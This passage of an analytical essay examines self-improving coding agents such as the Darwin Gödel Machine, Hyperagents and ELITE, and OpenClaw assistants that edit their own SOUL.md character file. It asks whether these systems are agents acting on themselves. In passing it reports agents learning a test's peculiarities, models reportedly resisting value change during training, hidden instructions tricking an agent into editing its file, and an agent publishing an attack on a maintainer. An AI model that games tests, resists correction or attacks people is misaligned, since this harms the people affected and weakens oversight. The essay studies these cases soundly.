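The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the procedure that turns its logs into a proposal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, regard this as its main limit. Engineers could add a second program to improve the procedure, but they would then need a third to improve the second, and so on. *Hyperagents* avoids the regress by putting the part that solves problems and the part that makes changes into one program, which can edit all of its own code.

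This version also worked outside programming. On designing rewards to train a simulated robot, its score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, but only to 0.213 when the part that made changes was held fixed. On predicting which research papers a conference would accept, its score rose from 0 to 0.710, though the original program scored 0 because it failed to give its answers in the required format. The system's additions to itself included a lasting memory and a way to track its performance. The improved method of making changes also helped on a new task, grading solutions to mathematical problems. But people still decided which language model the system used, how it was evaluated and, in the main experiments, how parents were chosen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

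Other successors choose parents or changes differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents based on how well their descendants do, not just on their own scores. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets an agent compare its failures on different problems, or compare its attempt with that of an agent from another line of descent. From the same starting point on 60 SWE-bench problems, the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 73.3%.

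An agent that keeps working toward the same test may learn the test's peculiarities. One precaution is to hide the test from the agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions a system called AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from it. Another precaution is to let the test improve along with the agent. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues let agents that review code evolve alongside the agents that write it. One reviewer judges all the code for a while, then a rival replaces it if the rival agrees better with a fixed set of correct verdicts. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer.

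On DeepSWE, another test of software repair, the best agent from this search solved 82.1% of problems it had not seen, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. This search can replace its reviewers, so less of it is fixed than in the systems Perrier had in mind, but the correct verdicts and the code that runs the competition stay the same.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that doesn't test how well a new agent solves problems before deciding whether to keep it. ELITE proposes several improvements and tries each on a separate copy of the same parent agent. The language model then reads the resulting code, works out which changes would fit together and writes a new agent that combines them. The new agent replaces its parent only if automatic checks confirm that it runs. Performance collapsed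 without checks on the separate copies, so the model's judgment was not enough by itself.

| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 problems | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 50.8% | about 93% |
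| ELITE | SWE-bench Pro, 60 problems | 60.0% | 85.6% |

Readers can't rank the methods from these rows, because the systems used different language models and problems. Ren and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running older methods on their own 60 problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%. Each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points, so ELITE finished less than one problem behind the Darwin machine and less than two behind the Huxley machine. The Mendel and Huxley machines differ by three problems on SWE-bench, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few repeat runs.

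### A model that writes its own training data

Unlike these systems, SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues described in 2025, changes the model's weights. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of its implications. Standard training then adjusts the model's weights to fit the notes. The researchers' program asks the model questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. Notes that lead to better answers earn a reward, so over time the model learns to write more useful ones. After this process, the model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone.

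SEAL writes the notes it is trained on, but it doesn't decide when it is trained or how it is tested. The researchers chose the passages, the training procedure and the reward. This self-modification resembles managerial control more than evaluative control, since the model would presumably learn a false note as readily as a true one.

Language models also help build other models. When people set the goals and supervise the work, the model is helping to build a successor, not changing itself. Some models have also reportedly acted during training in ways that would help preserve their existing values.

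### Assistants that edit their own character

OpenClaw is software for running a personal AI assistant with access to the user's messages and files. It keeps the assistant's character in a text file called SOUL.md, which it gives to the language model in normal sessions. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends including things like tone, opinions and boundaries. The model's weights don't change, and files like this one are its only memory of earlier sessions.

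OpenClaw supplies a template that ends, "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." The template also instructs the assistant to tell the user about any change. An edit doesn't have to pass a benchmark to be kept, and it lasts until the assistant or a person reverses it.

The user often starts the rewriting. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a newly installed assistant asks its user prepared questions, and the answers determine its name, style and preferences. The Japanese edition of OpenClaw's guide, *SOUL.md パーソナリティガイド*, includes a message that users can paste in to make the assistant rewrite its file with stronger opinions and fewer corporate rules, so the user chooses the character that the assistant writes.

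People also decide whether the assistant can edit the file. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) did not let its agents edit the file, to prevent their personalities from drifting. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the agent reads in a similar file that it is "becoming someone" and then that it must not modify the file.

The worry about drift came from a case that Scott Shambaugh described on his blog, The Shamblog. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on him after he commented on code it had submitted to matplotlib, a free charting library. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent's operator says that most of his messages to it were five to ten words long and that he did not review the attack before it appeared. Light supervision makes it more likely that an agent shaped its own character, but proving it would require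 a record of every edit to the file and what prompted it.

Whether editing the file changes the assistant's own dispositions depends on what counts as the assistant. If it is just the language model, the file is part of its surroundings, like the padding around a glass. If it is the model together with its files, the edit changes something intrinsic to it. The second view fits better, because many other assistants share the same model, and this one differs from them mostly in its files.

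*Autoreflection* (2026) questions whether an OpenClaw agent has a single self. The agent is spread over several places, and an outsider can hide instructions in a message that trick it into editing its own file. The paper argues that talk of self-reflection presupposes a self with boundaries. But a person who is tricked into taking a drug that changes her still has a self, even though the change wasn't her idea. Similarly, an edit in the agent's own file may come from someone else.

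### Does the Darwin Gödel Machine act on itself?

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a good test case for the distinctions between self-modification, self-directed action and agency, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe its parts in detail.

Self-modification in the bare sense requires only that a system's activity changes its later dispositions. A parent agent doesn't meet this condition, because its edits produce a separate successor and the archive keeps the parent unchanged. The machine as a whole does meet it, since its activity changes which agents it contains and how they will solve problems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried a version with no archive, which always rewrote the latest working agent. It is natural to describe that version as one system that changes over time. Live-SWE-agent is an even clearer case because, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026),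 it rewrites its own tools while it is working.

On a stricter view, the activity must also serve a norm of the system's own, as Barandiaran and colleagues require for minimal agency. The test scores don't provide one, because people chose the tests. The requirement that a new agent can still edit code is a better candidate. People wrote that rule too, but an agent that couldn't edit code couldn't produce offspring even without the rule. This is a little like a cell having to keep working in order to divide, except that the program doesn't have to do anything to stay in existence.

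Self-directed action requires more than acting intentionally on something that happens to be oneself. Suppose a pharmacist fills a prescription without noticing that the name on it is her own. She acts intentionally, and the medicine is for her, but she isn't intentionally medicating herself. A parent in the Darwin Gödel Machine may be in the same position, since it works on its own code but receives the job as an ordinary programming task. In the comparison run, the original agent kept making changes even though none of them affected it, so its editing didn't depend on its being the thing edited. A parent might still represent the code as its own, but the results don't require this.

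Before any change, the original agent plausibly already met Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of an agent when it repaired software. If someone altered its editing tool so that saving a file deleted the last line, the agent would probably notice the damage, because it reads the results of its commands, and use the other tool instead. It would then have adapted because its actions had different effects, as the definition requires. However, Abel and colleagues could describe it as following one unchanging policy of responding to the results of its commands.

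The conclusion is different for its changes to its own code. Suppose the researchers secretly reversed the scoring, so that the agents that solved the fewest problems were the most likely to become parents. A parent would go on proposing useful features, but over many rounds the archive would fill with the descendants of bad agents. Like the thermostat, the parent doesn't adapt by itself, but the parent and the selection rule together do.

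The circularity objection remains unanswered whether or not the original program was an agent before its first edit. If it was, its edits can't have made it one, and if it wasn't, they don't seem to have done so either. A better way of viewing files and a habit of trying several solutions make a program more capable, but a person could have written both into it from the start.

### Agents or search procedures?

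One could say these systems are agents changing themselves. A parent system examines its own failures, identifies something it lacks and writes the code to supply it. The comparison runs show that whether the part making the changes can itself improve affects the results. The system in *Hyperagents* also rewrites the method it uses to change itself.

One could also say that people designed a search procedure and the agents are what it searches through. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes this line of work as an effort to explore possible scaffolds efficiently. People started the search, chose what counts as success and wrote the rules for keeping candidates.

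The descriptions are compatible up to a point. A sheepdog breeder is searching for a better dog, and the dogs are still agents when they herd sheep, but only the breeder aims to improve the line. Likewise, the question about the machines is whose aim explains the changes.

Recent philosophical work gives more support for calling these programs agents than for crediting them with that aim. *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency* (van Lier, 2023) considers automated systems that carry out scientific research. Van Lier holds that such a system plays an active role if it can observe and intervene without a person's help, and argues that calling it an agent explains this role better than calling it an instrument. Objections to doing so, such as that the system has no mental states, should serve as standards for a good account of artificial agency. A coding agent observes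 and intervenes in this sense when it runs a program, reads the error and repairs the fault.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities that each come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. On this view, even a robotic vacuum cleaner has some claim to agency. The parent in the Darwin Gödel Machine would rate high on planning and low on autonomy. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, whereas living agents can revise even their final goals. They don't think agency requires that ability, so a program could be an agent even if people supplied every aim behind its rewriting.

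Rising scores can't show whose aim explains the changes, since they would rise in either case. Other experiments could provide better evidence:

- Researchers could tell a parent that the scoring had changed but leave the selection rule alone. If its proposals changed at once, its own grasp of the consequences would explain them. If proposals changed only after rounds of selection under a new rule, the search would explain them.
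- They could give the parent two sets of code and mislabel which was its own. An agent acting on itself should take special care with the code it believes it will have to run on, for instance by not risking an editing tool it expects to need later.
- They could give it permission to edit its code but no request to do so, and see whether it made changes that served some aim it also pursued elsewhere.

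The first result alone might show only that the program follows instructions well. A harder test would offer it a change that raised its score but interfered with something else it was trying to do. The woman who practised refusing whisky had her own reason, her health, and would have rejected a method that damaged it. ELITE comes closest to having a standard of its own, because the model uses its judgment rather than a score to decide which changes to combine, although people wrote the prompt that specifies what it should look for.
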